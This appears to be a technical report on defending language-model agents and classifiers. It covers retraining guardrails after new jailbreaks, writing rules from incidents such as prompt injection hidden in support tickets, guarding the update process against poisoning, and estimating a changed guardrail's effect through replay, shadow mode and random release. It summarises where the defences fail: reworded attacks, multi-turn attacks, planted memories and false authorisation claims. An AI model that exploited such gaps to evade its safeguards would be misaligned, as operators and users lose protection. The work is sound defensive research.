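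In tests on ten known jailbreak techniques, the detector identified 992 of 1,050 attacks as unusual. The guardrail needed a median of two updates, each using a single prompt, to reach its best detection rate on a technique. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85% when the updates changed only a small set of added parameters, but was 80% when the researchers retrained all the parameters.

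However, the researchers tested learning only on the 992 attacks that the detector had caught. The 58 it missed would not have triggered an update. The unusual prompts in the test were all attacks, so the results don't show what the system would learn from a new customer's harmless documents. The detector's task may also have been easier than in real traffic, because its ordinary training prompts were all shorter than 100 characters, while many jailbreaks are long.

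Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats. It scored 93.6 on classical Chinese and 94.5 on role-play, close to Sangfor's own guardrail, but only 18.8 on false territorial claims. A typical prompt in that category is an ordinary question about food that assumes a Chinese city belongs to another country. Because the form of these prompts is not unusual, the detector never flagged them and the guardrail never learned the category. The same happened with dangerous safety advice, where AdaptiveGuard scored 70.1.

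The comparison gave AdaptiveGuard an advantage on the other four threats, because Ming and colleagues let the guardrail learn from the whole batch even though the detector marked only 20% to 60% of the examples as unusual. AdaptiveGuard failed on the territorial claims because the trigger failed, so a better training method would not have helped.

### How far to trust Sangfor's results

The main evidence for automated updates comes from Sangfor, a vendor testing its own product on its own customers' traffic. Its security team confirmed the threats, defined what counted as harmful, and added some benign test cases. Ming and colleagues published their test sets, so outsiders can run other guardrails on them, but the traffic and the production guardrail remain private. They chose six of the 14 threats that the system closed as representative and give detailed results for those. A threat counted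 as closed when a new version of the guardrail passed Sangfor's release rule, which doesn't establish that fewer attacks on customers succeeded.

Comparisons with other guardrails partly measure differences in policy. Sangfor's categories follow the content rules of the jurisdiction where it operates, and include damage to the nation's reputation and false claims about its territory. Llama Guard scored 0.9 on the territorial claims, but its developers may not have intended it to block them.

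The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, because these make up nearly all of Sangfor's customer traffic. The results don't cover agents that use tools or attacks spread over several messages.

A more general problem is the release rule itself. F1 depends on the mix of harmful and benign prompts in the test set, so the same limit of 95 allows very different false-positive rates. If a guardrail catches every attack, it can still reach 95 with this many false alarms:

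| Test set | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | Most false alarms allowed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 357 | 399 | 37 | 9.3% |
| Role-play | 1,260 | 643 | 132 | 20.5% |
| Dangerous safety advice | 128 | 56 | 13 | 23.2% |

The original guardrail had an F1 score of 84.1 on the role-play set, but it wrongly flagged 66.9% of the benign prompts. A guardrail that blocked everything would score 79.7 on that set. F1 can also make a guardrail look better than it is when a test set contains no benign prompts, as in three sets that Ming and colleagues built from published attacks. On one of these, the final version's F1 score of 92.4 means it caught 429 of 500 attacks and missed 14%.

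Operators also can't use the published false-positive rates to estimate how many customers would be wrongly blocked in production. At the 1.5% measured in the gambling test, a service with 1,000,000 requests a day would have about 15,000 false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's earlier systems was difficult to deploy partly because it refused 0.38% of production traffic. Sangfor's rate on ordinary requests is probably much lower than its test rate, because its benign test prompts are largely traffic that the guardrail had wrongly flagged and look-alikes written to be difficult. Ming and colleagues don't report the rate on ordinary requests, so nobody outside the company can say how much lower it is.

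An operator who adopts this procedure could improve the release rule in three ways. It could set separate limits for the detection rate and the false-positive rate, and measure false positives on a large sample of ordinary traffic as well as on look-alikes. It could compare the score on each earlier threat with that of the best version so far instead of the previous one, because a drop of 5 points in each of four rounds would pass Sangfor's rule and take a score from 97 to 77. It could also add general tests to the rule. In the gambling round, the score on a public moderation benchmark from OpenAI fell from 77.8 to 73.8, and the rule would have allowed a much larger drop because it covers only threats from earlier rounds.

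### Protecting the update process

An attacker who can feed examples into the update process can corrupt the resulting guardrail, as *Rapid Poison* (2026) demonstrates for Rapid Response. The operator can reduce this risk by requiring human confirmation, testing on data that outsiders cannot influence, and keeping the ability to undo an update.

Sangfor deliberately has people confirm the threat at the start of each round, which takes about two hours. Full automation would remove that delay, but it would also let anyone who could trigger an update influence the training data. However, people confirm only the description and the initial examples. The roughly 4,000 generated examples get automated checks, so it would be sensible for reviewers to read a random sample of these too.

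The test data should come from sources that the update process cannot write to, such as prompts that the operator's staff collected and labelled earlier. It needs plenty of benign prompts, because a corrupted update might block legitimate users instead of letting attacks through. Stored training examples also need protection, because they are used to train every future version. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, reversing the labels on 1% of the stored examples made accuracy collapse almost completely. Any test would reveal a collapse that large, but damage limited to one subject might show up only if the trusted test data covers that subject.

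To be able to undo an update, the operator has to keep earlier versions of the guardrail with their thresholds and a record of which batch of data went into each. Going back to an earlier version removes the protection added since. If Sangfor returned from version 4 to version 3, its score on gambling would fall from 98.6 to 60.0. Because each version starts from the same base model, the company can instead leave out the suspect batch and retrain on the rest, which takes about six hours. If the corrupted version has already been in service, the operator should also repeat the selection of examples for any later rounds, because it used that version to help choose them.

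## Writing context-dependent rules from observed attacks

A retrained classifier judges whether text looks like an attack. For an agent, the operator can also write a rule about what it may do. If instructions hidden in an email make an agent try to send customer records to a stranger, a rule can block the action however the attacker words the email.

### When a rule is better than retraining

A rule is quicker to produce than a retrained model. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which an agent writes a new rule after each incident. Writing the rule took 36 to 94 seconds on average, depending on the type of agent, whereas a round of retraining at Sangfor took about 16 hours. The comparison is biased towards rules, because the time given for them includes no human review.

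People can also read rules, so when a customer complains about a blocked action, staff can find the rule responsible and correct it without affecting unrelated requests. Retraining a classifier to fix the same mistake might change how it handles those requests.

Rules work best on actions with clearly defined fields. A payment has a recipient and an amount, so a rule can require approval above a fixed sum. A chat message has no such fields, and attackers can reword it in many ways, which is why the regular expressions in Rapid Response missed many altered attacks.

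A rule is also a poor choice when the harm lies in the meaning of a long text. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for agents in which a language model studies failed sessions and writes new protections. In one test, an attacker asked an agent to write a software package that would secretly steal login details. The system wrote a rule that looked for two suspicious terms on the same line, but the package had them on different lines, so the attack succeeded again. When the system instead added a general instruction about this kind of theft to the agent's prompt, the agent refused.

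### How context separates attacks from routine work

An engineer's agent may read a stored password to find out why a program failed, while an agent under an attacker's influence may run the same command to steal the password. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives several such pairs. In another, an agent uploads files to a storage service that the company has approved, which can be routine work, or theft if an attacker controls the destination folder. Because the service is approved in both cases, a list of approved services would allow the theft.

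Yang tested whether more rules could solve the problem, using 189 realistic actions. An existing set of 170 rules classified 48% of them correctly, and adding a set for cloud services raised this to 56%. The added rules made no difference in three of the eight categories (databases, monitoring and software packages), where a language model acting as a judge was right 78% to 86% of the time.

Yang concludes that rules cannot separate actions that differ only in intent. The results don't fully support this, because the new rules raised accuracy in two other categories that Yang also classes as depending on intent, from 52% to 65% on outgoing network traffic and from 36% to 48% on automated software builds. Yang's rules check only the action and its arguments. A rule that uses facts from outside the action, such as who asked for it, can separate some pairs of identical commands.

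| Context | Example of a condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The user asked for a summary, so the agent has no reason to delete files | The request is vague, or the user changes it halfway |
| User role | Only payroll staff may change bank details | An attacker uses a stolen payroll account |
| Tool | Sending email needs approval, searching it does not | Another tool can send the same data |
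| Data sensitivity | Files labelled confidential may not leave the company | Someone copies the text into an unlabelled file |
| Destination | Customer records may go only to listed partners | The attacker has access to a listed partner's storage |

These facts have to come from a source that attackers can't write to. In one of Ruan and colleagues' tests, a user asked an agent to list the programs that run with special privileges and said it was for a security audit. Such a list helps attackers look for weaknesses. The system had written a policy with an exception for authorised audits, and the agent accepted the user's claim and produced the list, although nothing had confirmed that the user was authorised. A rule should therefore take the user's role from the company's account system, not from the conversation.

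### From an incident record to a rule

Suppose instructions hidden in a support ticket made a customer-service agent export customer records to an outside address. The incident record contains the user's request, the ticket and the agent's actions in order. The operator can turn it into a rule in six steps:

1. Find the dangerous element. Here it is the export, and the argument that made it harmful is the destination. The harmful action is often not the last one in the record, because agents go on to check their work or tidy up. If the harm was entirely in text that the agent wrote, a rule about actions won't help.
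2. State the condition that makes the action harmful. Some staff export records to outside addresses every day. The rule could block an export only if the destination is not a listed partner and the agent has already read text from outside the company in that session.
3. Generalise the rule. It should not mention this ticket or this address, because the attacker will change both. It should cover every tool that can send records out, including email and shared links.
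4. Test it on benign sessions that played no part in writing it. These should include sessions that resemble the attack, such as an accountant sending records to an auditor.
5. Limit its scope to the agents that can read customer records, so that it can't interfere with others.
6. Give it an owner, who answers complaints about it, and an expiry date, on which the owner must justify keeping it.

At the third step, language models tend to write rules that are too narrow or too broad. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5 write rules for detecting incidents with a simulated household robot. One kind of rule covered only putting a metal fork in a microwave, so it could miss other dangerous objects. Another stated only that a microwave may cause a fire, which is too vague to identify the risky action and leads to more false alarms. A rule about metal objects in microwaves would avoid both problems. On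 coding tasks, rules written by GPT-5 detected 85% of incidents, compared with 96% for rules written by people.

A catalogue of known attack techniques can help generalise a rule beyond the attack that prompted it. *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) uses one to extend the rules that detect intrusions in ordinary company networks. The system looks for techniques that are in the same category as the observed one, have similar descriptions, or need the same access. It then discards those that could not occur on the company's systems, such as Mac techniques in a company that uses only Windows. The researchers report that about 92% of the new rules detected the original behaviour when attackers varied their technique. An agent operator could do something similar by listing every way of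 sending data out of the company, then crossing out those its agents can't use.

### Are four lost attacks worth 388 fewer false alarms?

Suppose the operator tests the export rule on 100,000 benign sessions and 50 attacks, with and without the two context conditions (all numbers are invented):

| Rule | Attacks caught | Benign sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any export of customer records to an outside address | 45 | 400 | 45 / 445 = 10% |
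| The same, if the destination is not a listed partner and the agent has read outside text | 41 | 12 | 41 / 53 = 77% |

The conditions remove 388 false alarms but miss four attacks that the broader rule catches, or 97 false alarms removed for each attack missed. If a reviewer needs five minutes per false alarm, the broader rule adds about 32 hours of work, or eight hours for each additional attack it catches. That extra work is worthwhile if an attack exposes thousands of customers' records, but probably not if it exposes one customer's delivery address. If the rule blocks exports automatically instead of sending them for review, the broader version also stops 388 legitimate exports.

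The operator can combine the two versions by blocking the 53 sessions that meet both conditions and asking a person to approve the export in the other 392. Only four of those 392 sessions are attacks, and people often miss rare cases, so the reviewer may not catch all four.

The four lost attacks are also worth reading. If all of them sent data to a listed partner's storage, the operator could limit how many records an agent may send to any partner in a day, which might catch these attacks with few extra false alarms.

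The test gives only rough estimates. With 41 of 50 attacks caught, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 69% to 90%. If the operator chose the conditions after looking at the same 50 attacks, the rule will probably do worse on new ones. With a tenth as many attacks in the same traffic, precision would fall from 77% to about 25%.

### Rules that agents write after each incident

AIR automates most of this procedure. After each action, the agent checks plain-language descriptions of incidents that the tool it just used could cause. If one matches, the agent limits the damage, stops the task and writes a rule for checking future plans. In one example, an agent copied a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. It deleted the copy, then wrote a rule against plans that copy files from system folders into users' folders.

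Xiao and colleagues ran the same risky tasks three times, letting the agents add or revise rules after each incident:

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated household robot | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Computer use | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

A few rules prevented nearly all repeats. But every round used the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't measure protection against new attacks.

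The false-alarm test is also incomplete. The system raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but the researchers did not report how many safe plans the new rules would block. For example, the rule about system folders could stop an administrator from copying harmless configuration files. The computer-use agent failed 27 of its 35 safe tasks for unrelated reasons, so it may never have reached the steps where a false alarm was likely.

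These plain-language rules are less predictable than the usual kind because a language model has to interpret them. The incident checks also made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer. Because the agent checks its own plans, hidden instructions that mislead the agent might mislead the check as well.

### Why 97 rules barely helped against new attacks

Ruan and colleagues' system chooses between two kinds of protection after each failure. If the harm came from a recognisable action, a language model writes a rule that matches the tool's name and arguments. Otherwise, it revises a short written policy that the agent reads before it acts. The researchers used half of the attacks to develop the protections and the other half to test them. The table gives the percentage of test attacks that succeeded:

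| Attack | No added protection | Rules only | Policy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request from the user | 66.3 | 53.0 | 16.9 | 12.1 |
| Instructions hidden in outside material | 20.5 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| False information planted in the agent's memory | 63.9 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 13.9 |
| Compromised add-on | 60.5 | 45.7 | 12.3 | 7.4 |
| Request refined by trial and error | 36.1 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 26.5 |
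| Harmful task spread over several messages | 30.9 | 26.5 | 4.8 | 12.1 |

Small differences here mean little, because the paper's text gives different figures for the combined system, such as 6.7% instead of 13.9% for planted memories. It is clearer that rules alone helped substantially only against planted memories and compromised add-ons, and that the policy did much better in four of the six rows.

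For attacks spread over several messages, the system accumulated 97 rules in five rounds. The attack success rate fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the sessions it learned from, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on the test sessions. Most of the rules were tied to details of particular attacks. In one case, the attacker assembled a forbidden command from harmless-looking pieces over several messages, and none of the 18 rules then in force matched it.

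Adding rules to the policy raised the success rate of these attacks from 4.8% to 12.1%. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the rules handled many of the failures during development, which left the policy with fewer examples to learn from. An operator who writes a rule for every incident could have the same problem if those incidents never reach the classifier's training data.

The results also depended on which model wrote the protections. When GPT-5.5 wrote them, the success rate of attacks through planted memories fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, but the agent's score on the user's legitimate task in those sessions fell from 57.8% to 7.2%. On 25 ordinary tasks without an attack, the agent scored 94.9%. Testing only ordinary sessions would have missed the drop in task scores, so operators should also check whether users can finish their work in sessions where an attack occurs.

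AgentTrust creates rules only for attacks with a fixed, recognisable pattern. A language model judges the actions that the existing rules don't decide, and if its verdict rests on such a pattern, the system turns the pattern into a rule. If the verdict depends on intent, the system stores it for the judge to consult later, provided that two judges agreed on it. Consulting stored verdicts raised accuracy on these intent-dependent actions from 70% to 84%. Copying the verdict from the most similar past action was right only about 58% of the time, because the past action most similar to an attack is often harmless.

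In a simulation, the share of actions that needed the judge fell from 50% to 44% as the system added rules. Yang also reports that the system blocked no benign actions in a stream of 45,000 actions. This is weaker evidence than 45,000 distinct actions would provide, because the simulation replayed stored verdicts, apparently for the same 189 actions. The count of blocks excludes warnings and requests for human review, which can still interrupt someone's work.

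### Allowed lists and policies that need no attack

Rules based on incidents cover only attacks like those already seen. An operator can instead describe what an agent is for and block everything else. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber does this for its customer-facing assistants. Each assistant has plain-language lists of allowed and blocked requests and answers. A language model uses these lists to decide whether to let each message through.

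The researchers compared different lists on 2,000 messages to and from four imaginary assistants. Half of the messages were legitimate, and the rest were attacks or requests outside the assistant's purpose:

| What the model receives | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Legitimate messages wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
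| A blocked list | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| An allowed list, revised once | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Both lists | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

Adding a blocked list to the allowed list caught 27 more of the messages the model should have blocked, but it also wrongly blocked 46 more legitimate ones. In real traffic, where nearly all messages are legitimate, the extra false alarms would outnumber the extra catches by far more. However, the test favours allowed lists, because the researchers used the same lists to decide which messages were legitimate. In production, Uber reports wrongly blocking fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and missing fewer than 2% of those it should have blocked, but it gives no sample sizes.

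People control every change to the lists. When monitoring reveals an error, a separate program can propose a correction, but only as a draft. Staff test the draft on clear-cut cases, attacks and recent traffic, leaving out the examples that prompted the change. An independent reviewer must approve the draft before it goes live. The new version runs first in shadow mode and then on a limited share of traffic, and staff can restore the old version at any point.

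Readable lists can also help an attacker who obtains them. Pal and colleagues gave automated attackers different amounts of information about the guardrail, and the exact text of the allowed list helped them most. Even then, the guardrail blocked over 85% of the strongest attacker's attempts, compared with over 90% in the other tests. The attacking models often refused to write attacks, so a determined person might do better.

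Uber's guardrail checks messages but not the actions an agent takes between them, so it could not have stopped the export in the example above. Conseca, a design from 2025, restricts actions using a policy derived from the user's task rather than from observed attacks. If a user asks for a summary of support tickets, the policy might let the agent only read tickets and write one document. If a ticket contained a hidden instruction to export customer records, the policy would then block the export.

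A policy based on the task is weaker when the attack resembles the task. If the user asks the agent to send records to an auditor, the policy has to allow sending, and an attacker may only need to substitute a different address. The policy also doesn't help much when the user is the attacker, because the user's request determines what it allows. Ruan and colleagues add that such systems write a new policy for each task, but only with the kinds of restriction their designers chose in advance. Incident-based rules can cover some of these gaps, so an operator could use the task to set an agent's basic permissions and add rules for attacks that still succeed.

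### Keeping the rules working together

Two sensible rules can conflict. Suppose one lets finance staff email invoices to customers and another blocks emails containing bank details. Each rule may pass its own test, but most invoices contain bank details, so the second rule blocks emails that the first was meant to allow. Pal and colleagues look for overlaps between allowed and blocked lists and resolve each one before release, so that only one entry applies to each kind of request. An operator should also test every new rule together with the existing ones.

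Rules also pile up, because deleting one feels riskier than keeping it. To find redundant rules, the operator can count, for each rule, the known attacks that only that rule catches. If the count is zero, the rule adds false alarms and no protection against those attacks.

A rule that hasn't matched anything for three months is harder to judge, because the attack may have stopped, attackers may have found a way around the rule, or a developer may have renamed the tool it refers to. Repeating the original attack in a test environment shows whether the rule still works. If nobody renews the rule by its expiry date, setting it to record matches without blocking them is safer than deleting it at once, because the operator can then see whether the attack returns.

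A rule with a low overall false-positive rate can still wrongly flag one group of users far more often than others. Suppose 9 of the 12 benign sessions flagged by the export rule came from a regional office with 2,000 of the 100,000 sessions, because the office works with a local firm that isn't on the partner list. The false-positive rate would be 0.45% for that office, about 150 times the 0.003% for everyone else. The operator can find such differences by breaking down false alarms by office, language, role and customer before release, and again when the rule is due for renewal.

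The operator could add the local firm to the partner list once someone has checked it. Exempting the whole office instead would let an attacker who took over one of its accounts export records freely.

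## Estimating what a changed guardrail would have done

Before releasing a new rule, a retrained classifier or a different threshold, an operator wants to know how many more attacks it would stop and how many more people it would wrongly block. Stored traffic is hard to use for this because the current guardrail has already shaped it. When the guardrail blocks a request, the model doesn't answer, so the operator can't see what the user would have done with the answer.

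### Stricter changes are easier to test than looser ones

Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem*, the 2017 paper that introduced the term, uses the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether that defendant would have failed to return, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed whether the staff or an AI system was right about loans that the staff had approved and the system would have rejected, but there were no records for loans that the staff had rejected and the system would have approved, because those loans were never made.

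Guardrails have the same asymmetry. The log contains answers only to requests that the current guardrail allowed, so reviewers can judge the answers that a stricter guardrail would have prevented, but they have no answers to judge for the extra requests that a looser one would have allowed.

Suppose a writing assistant's guardrail blocks suspected spam, such as requests for bulk promotional messages, when the score is 0.80 or higher. Customers complain, and the operator considers raising the threshold to 0.90, which would release 4,000 requests a day that the guardrail now blocks. The operator can't tell from the logs how many of these are harmful, so the number could be anywhere from none to all. If one harmful release is as bad as *c* wrongful blocks, the daily effect, measured in wrongful blocks, lies between a gain of 4,000 and a loss of 4,000*c*. This fits a general result by Ben-Michael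 and colleagues, which D'Amour explains, that the width of such a range is proportional to the share of cases that the current system refuses and the new one would accept.

Standard corrections for biased samples, such as giving extra weight to allowed requests that resemble the blocked ones, often fail here, even if the records include everything that influenced the original decisions, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). With a fixed threshold, reweighting fails because no allowed request has a score of 0.85, so there is nothing to reweight.

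An operator has one advantage over a lender, because the text of a blocked request still exists, so the operator can have the model answer it later.

### Replay and shadow mode

Replay is the safest test because it exposes no user to a new decision. The operator runs the new guardrail on stored requests and answers and counts the decisions that change. If reviewers then label a sample of those changes, replay can measure the effect of a stricter guardrail. Replay is unacceptable if the operator has promised customers not to store their conversations or reuse them for testing. To replay a probe, the operator must run the main model again, because the probe reads activations instead of text.

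*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) replayed 2,248 stored results from a test of biology assistants through a second moderator, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 512 cases (23%) there was no answer to judge, nearly always because the assistant's provider had refused the request. Among the 1,664 cases with valid decisions from both moderators, Gemini allowed 508 answers that the original moderator, Claude, had refused, cut or given a warning. This replay shows how much the two moderators disagree, but an operator would need further labels to find out which was right.

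The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends running the new guardrail in shadow mode next, so that it only records what it would do with live traffic. After that, it recommends a limited release, then a full release only once the team has tested its monitoring and its ability to roll back.

Live traffic can reveal errors that stored tests miss. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for fabricated content in an AI agent's output. On its first day in shadow mode, a signal for repeated boilerplate flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately share. The offline test had raised no false alarms, but it contained only four benign cases. The developers fixed the signal that day, and the monitor flagged nothing in the next 26 days. By the rule of three, 26 days without a flag are consistent with a false alarm on up to about 11%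 of days. They also don't show how many real failures the monitor would catch.

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial at Pinterest of a model that decides which uncertain items can skip human review. The model ran in shadow mode beside the older system for three weeks before Pinterest put it into service. The share of items skipping review then rose from 20.48% to 41.99%, with a slightly lower estimated miss rate. The paper reports results measured on live traffic separately from those of its replay experiments. An operator's release report should do the same, since a gain in replay may not appear on live traffic.

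If the new guardrail scores answers, shadow mode can't fully test it on answers the live guardrail stops, because the new guardrail receives only the part already written, or nothing. Shadow mode also delays protection, and a three-week wait would be unacceptable if an attack is already causing serious harm and the new guardrail is known to block it.

### Anthropic's month of shadow traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, reports the largest published test of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system in shadow mode for a month and found that it would have refused 0.05% of production queries. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers had refused 0.38%. On a million queries a day, those rates would mean 500 and 3,800 refusals, respectively.

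Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87% drop. But the paper also gives refusal rates for several intermediate systems:

| System | Production queries refused | Computing cost relative to the second row |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, as originally reported | 0.38% | not given |
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers, later version | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 150% |
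| Two stages, without a probe | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages, with a probe (the final system) | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The second system has the same basic design as the first generation, yet it refused only 0.073% of queries. About nine-tenths of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore seems to come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds, training data or traffic. Two of the intermediate systems also refused fewer queries than the final one, whose clearest advantage is that it uses less compute.

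The two documents also define the rates differently. Cunningham and colleagues give the 0.38% as a total refusal rate, while Anthropic's summary describes it as an increase in refusals. An increase over an unprotected model differs from a total, so the 87% is approximate.

Anthropic relied on red teams to measure misses. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the system in the second row. At the older system's rate, red teams would find an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system may well be more robust, but the difference could be due to chance.

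### Generating answers that nobody receives

To estimate the effect of a looser guardrail, the operator can have the main model answer a sample of blocked requests, withhold the answers from users and ask reviewers to judge them. In the spam example, reviewers could read 400 of the 4,000 answers. They may find that the model refuses many of the requests itself, in which case blocking them made no difference.

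This test supplies most of what the logs are missing when the harm is in the answer itself, as with instructions for something dangerous. It is often better than releasing blocked requests. Stripe has no equivalent, because a payments company can't find out whether a payment was fraudulent by simulating it.

This method is unacceptable in some areas, though. A detailed answer about weapons that could kill many people is dangerous even in a company's own storage, and reviewers shouldn't need to read it. An agent's actions are also hard to test this way. The operator can let the agent act in an isolated copy of the system, but must never carry out a blocked payment or deletion just to see the result.

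When a guardrail withholds an answer, its operator cannot observe what the user would have done next. For example, a promotional message may be spam or an ordinary newsletter depending on who receives it, and the operator can find out which only by releasing the message.

### Random release at Stripe

Detecting payment fraud resembles guardrail work in that harmful cases are rare and both kinds of error have serious consequences. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at about 1 in 1,000 payments. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains how Stripe tested changes to its fraud detector by deliberately letting some suspicious payments through.

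Stripe saw the need for this when it retrained its fraud detector. In the talk's example, a model trained at the end of 2013 does well in testing and begins to block payments that score above 50. A year later, the team trains a new model with the same features and amount of data, and it does much worse. The old model had been blocking the payments that looked most like fraud, so the new data had no outcomes for them. Manapat says that fraudsters do adapt, but that their adapting does not explain such a large drop. A guardrail team could easily mistake the effect of its own blocking for drift.

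Stripe's simplest remedy was to allow a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise block. In Manapat's example, 100,000 of a million payments score above the blocking threshold of 50. The company releases 5,000 of those, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20, so there are about 80,000 fraudulent payments above the threshold. If 10,000 more score below it, the model detects 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

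A payment that scores 51 is much less certain to be fraudulent than one that scores 100, so releasing both equally often wastes money on obvious fraud. Stripe therefore lowers the chance of release as the score rises. For each payment, the system draws a random number, compares it with the release probability for that score, and records the score, the probability, the original decision and the final one. Analysts then give every allowed payment a weight of one divided by its probability of being allowed:

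| Score | Chance of being allowed | Fraudulent? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | No | 1 |
| 45 | 100% | Yes | 1 |
| between 50 and 62 | 25% | No | 4 |
| 65 | 20% | Yes | 5 |

With the threshold at 50, the payments that the model would block have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraudulent, so precision is 56% and the detection rate is 5 out of 6, or 83%. With the threshold at 62, the model would block only the last payment, which raises precision to 100% and leaves the detection rate at 83%. Four payments are too few to draw conclusions from, but with millions of them Stripe can use the same table to test any number of thresholds and models it has never used. An ordinary experiment that gives two groups of customers different models can compare only those two models.

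Very low release probabilities make the estimate unstable. If Stripe allows one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each one it allows has a weight of 10,000. Manapat's chart of the detector's performance over the previous 90 days jumps whenever such a payment enters or leaves the window. Gao and colleagues limit extreme weights for this reason and report unweighted figures as a check. The limit makes the estimate steadier but biases it. If a harmful item with a weight of 10,000 counts as only 100, the estimate leaves out most of the harm that item represents.

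Stripe can treat the fraud it lets through as a research expense, and Manapat imagines a risk team allowing $10,000 of it a month. A guardrail operator can't set a similar budget for help with weapons, sexual abuse of children or serious cyberattacks, or for an agent's irreversible actions, because the harm falls on other people and a refund wouldn't repair it. Random release is acceptable only for low-severity blocks, which the operator has to choose by category rather than by score, because the score measures the likelihood of harm and not its severity.

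### Is a threshold of 0.90 worth it?

An operator could plausibly release some suspected spam at random. Suppose that in one day it releases a random 5% of the 4,000 requests blocked with scores between 0.80 and 0.90, or 200 requests. Reviewers follow up recipients' complaints, read the accounts' later requests and find that 6 of the 200 were harmful. Each released request represents 20 blocked ones, so an estimated 120 of the 4,000 were harmful.

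For a count of 6, the 95% Poisson interval is 2.2 to 13.1. Multiplying by 20 gives roughly 44 to 261 harmful requests a day.

The other 3,880 blocks were wrongful. Raising the threshold would therefore prevent about 3,880 wrongful blocks but allow 120 harmful releases, which is about 32 wrongful blocks prevented for each harmful release. The change is worthwhile only if one harmful release does less damage than about 32 wrongful blocks. An operator who thinks one spam campaign does as much damage as 200 frustrated customers should keep the threshold at 0.80, while one who thinks it does only as much as five should raise it.

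At the ends of the interval, the break-even point is 14 or 90 wrongful blocks, so an operator whose own figure is 40 can't decide yet. If the test ran for ten days at the same rates, it would release 2,000 requests, 60 of them harmful. The interval would narrow to between 92 and 154 a day, and the break-even point to between 25 and 43. The operator still couldn't decide, because 40 falls within that range, and the longer test would release 54 more harmful requests.

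An operator can use the same records to evaluate a compromise, such as a threshold of 0.86. Suppose 120 of the 200 released requests scored below 0.86, and only one of those 120 was harmful. The new threshold would then release about 2,400 requests a day, of which an estimated 20 would be harmful. Because that estimate depends on a single harmful request, its interval is wide, from about 1 to 111.

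### Weighted counts and predictions

The calculation that turned 6 into 120 is called inverse-propensity weighting. Let *y* be 1 if an allowed request turned out to be harmful and 0 otherwise, let *p* be the probability that the old system would allow it, and let *a* be 1 if the new guardrail would allow it and 0 if not. The estimated number of harmful requests that the new guardrail would allow is:

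*H* = Σ *a*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ, summed over all requests that the old system allowed

The estimate is unbiased if the operator records *p* correctly and if *p* is above zero wherever the new guardrail would allow a request. Statisticians call the second condition common support.

A normalised version of the estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of relying on the intended release rate. *A comparative study of counterfactual estimators* (Nedelec, Le Roux and Perchet, 2017) shows that the basic version is close to the best possible when outcomes vary a lot relative to their average. The normalised version does better when they hardly vary. The basic version therefore suits estimates for harmful requests, which are 3% of the blocks, and the normalised version suits estimates for benign ones, which are 97%.

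Suppose each request in a group of 4,000 has an independent 5% chance of release, and 220 are released instead of the expected 200. Of those 220, 213 are benign. The basic estimate of benign requests in the group is 213 × 20 = 4,260, which is impossible because the group has only 4,000 requests. The normalised estimate is 213/220 × 4,000, or about 3,873.

Nedelec and colleagues also consider data collected under several policies. Suppose the operator released 1% of these blocks in one week and 10% in the next, with 4,000 blocks each week. The basic method gives the released requests weights of 100 and 10. Dividing by the average probability, 5.5%, is better and gives them all a weight of about 18. If 3% of the blocks are harmful, this reduces the standard error for the two-week total from about 115 to about 65. But pooling requires the harmful share to be the same in both weeks, which is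 doubtful if a campaign started in between.

The doubly robust estimator adds predictions. An AI judge or another model predicts *m*, the chance that releasing a given request would cause harm, for all 4,000 blocks. The released requests then correct its errors:

*H* = Σ *m*ᵢ over all the blocks + Σ (*y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ) / *p*ᵢ over the released ones

Suppose the judge marks 150 of the 4,000 as harmful. It marks 8 of the 200 released, including 5 of the 6 that really were harmful. The estimate is 150 + 20 × (6 − 8) = 110. Its standard error is about 39, compared with 48 for the weighted count alone.

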